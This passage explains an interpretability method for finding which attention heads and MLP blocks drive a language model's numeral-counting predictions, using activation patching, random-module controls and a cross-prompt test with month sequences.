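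To find the modules behind one prediction, the researcher first measures how much higher the model scores the correct continuation than a plausible wrong one, such as "6" over "5". On half of the numeral prompts, they then patch each module, replacing its output with the one it produces on a prompt whose numbers are out of order. They select the ten modules whose patches change the score difference most, say eight attention heads and two MLP blocks.

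To test the other prediction, the same ten modules are ablated on the month prompts by patching in values from prompts with the months out of order. For the repetition prompts, the replacement values come from prompts that break the repeating pattern. The numeral results come from the half of the prompts not used to select the modules.

**Comparison with random modules.** Each random set also has eight heads and two MLP blocks, preferably from the same layers. Without this match, ablating a set with more MLP blocks could do more damage simply because every task needs MLP blocks. The table shows how much each ablation reduces the model's preference for the correct answer.

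| Modules patched | Counting numerals | Counting months | Repeating numerals | Repeating months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten selected for counting numerals | 80% | 65% | 15% | 12% |
| Ten random modules, average of 100 sets | 10% | 9% | 11% | 10% |

The selected modules matter almost as much for counting months as for counting numerals, but for repetition they matter hardly more than random modules. If none of the 100 random sets reduces month counting by 65% or more, the effect on months is unlikely to be due to chance. If the modules merely handled numerals, repeating numerals would suffer about as much as counting them, and counting months would barely suffer. If all four values in the first row were high, the modules would probably be general-purpose.

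The researcher should also run the test in the other direction, starting from the modules selected for months, because month prompts might depend on all the numeral modules and several others. The two predictions would then share only part of a mechanism.

Two predictions can depend on the same modules even if those modules do different things in each case. To test whether they do the same thing, the researcher can run "March, April, May" while replacing the selected heads' outputs with those from "6, 7, 8". If the heads carry a position in a sequence, regardless of the symbols, the model should answer "September", the ninth month. An answer of "9" would suggest that they carry the numeral itself. If the model still answers "June", the heads don't determine which month comes next, at least not in a form that the two kinds of prompt share. An incoherent answer would be inconclusive, because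 the replacement might have disrupted the model.
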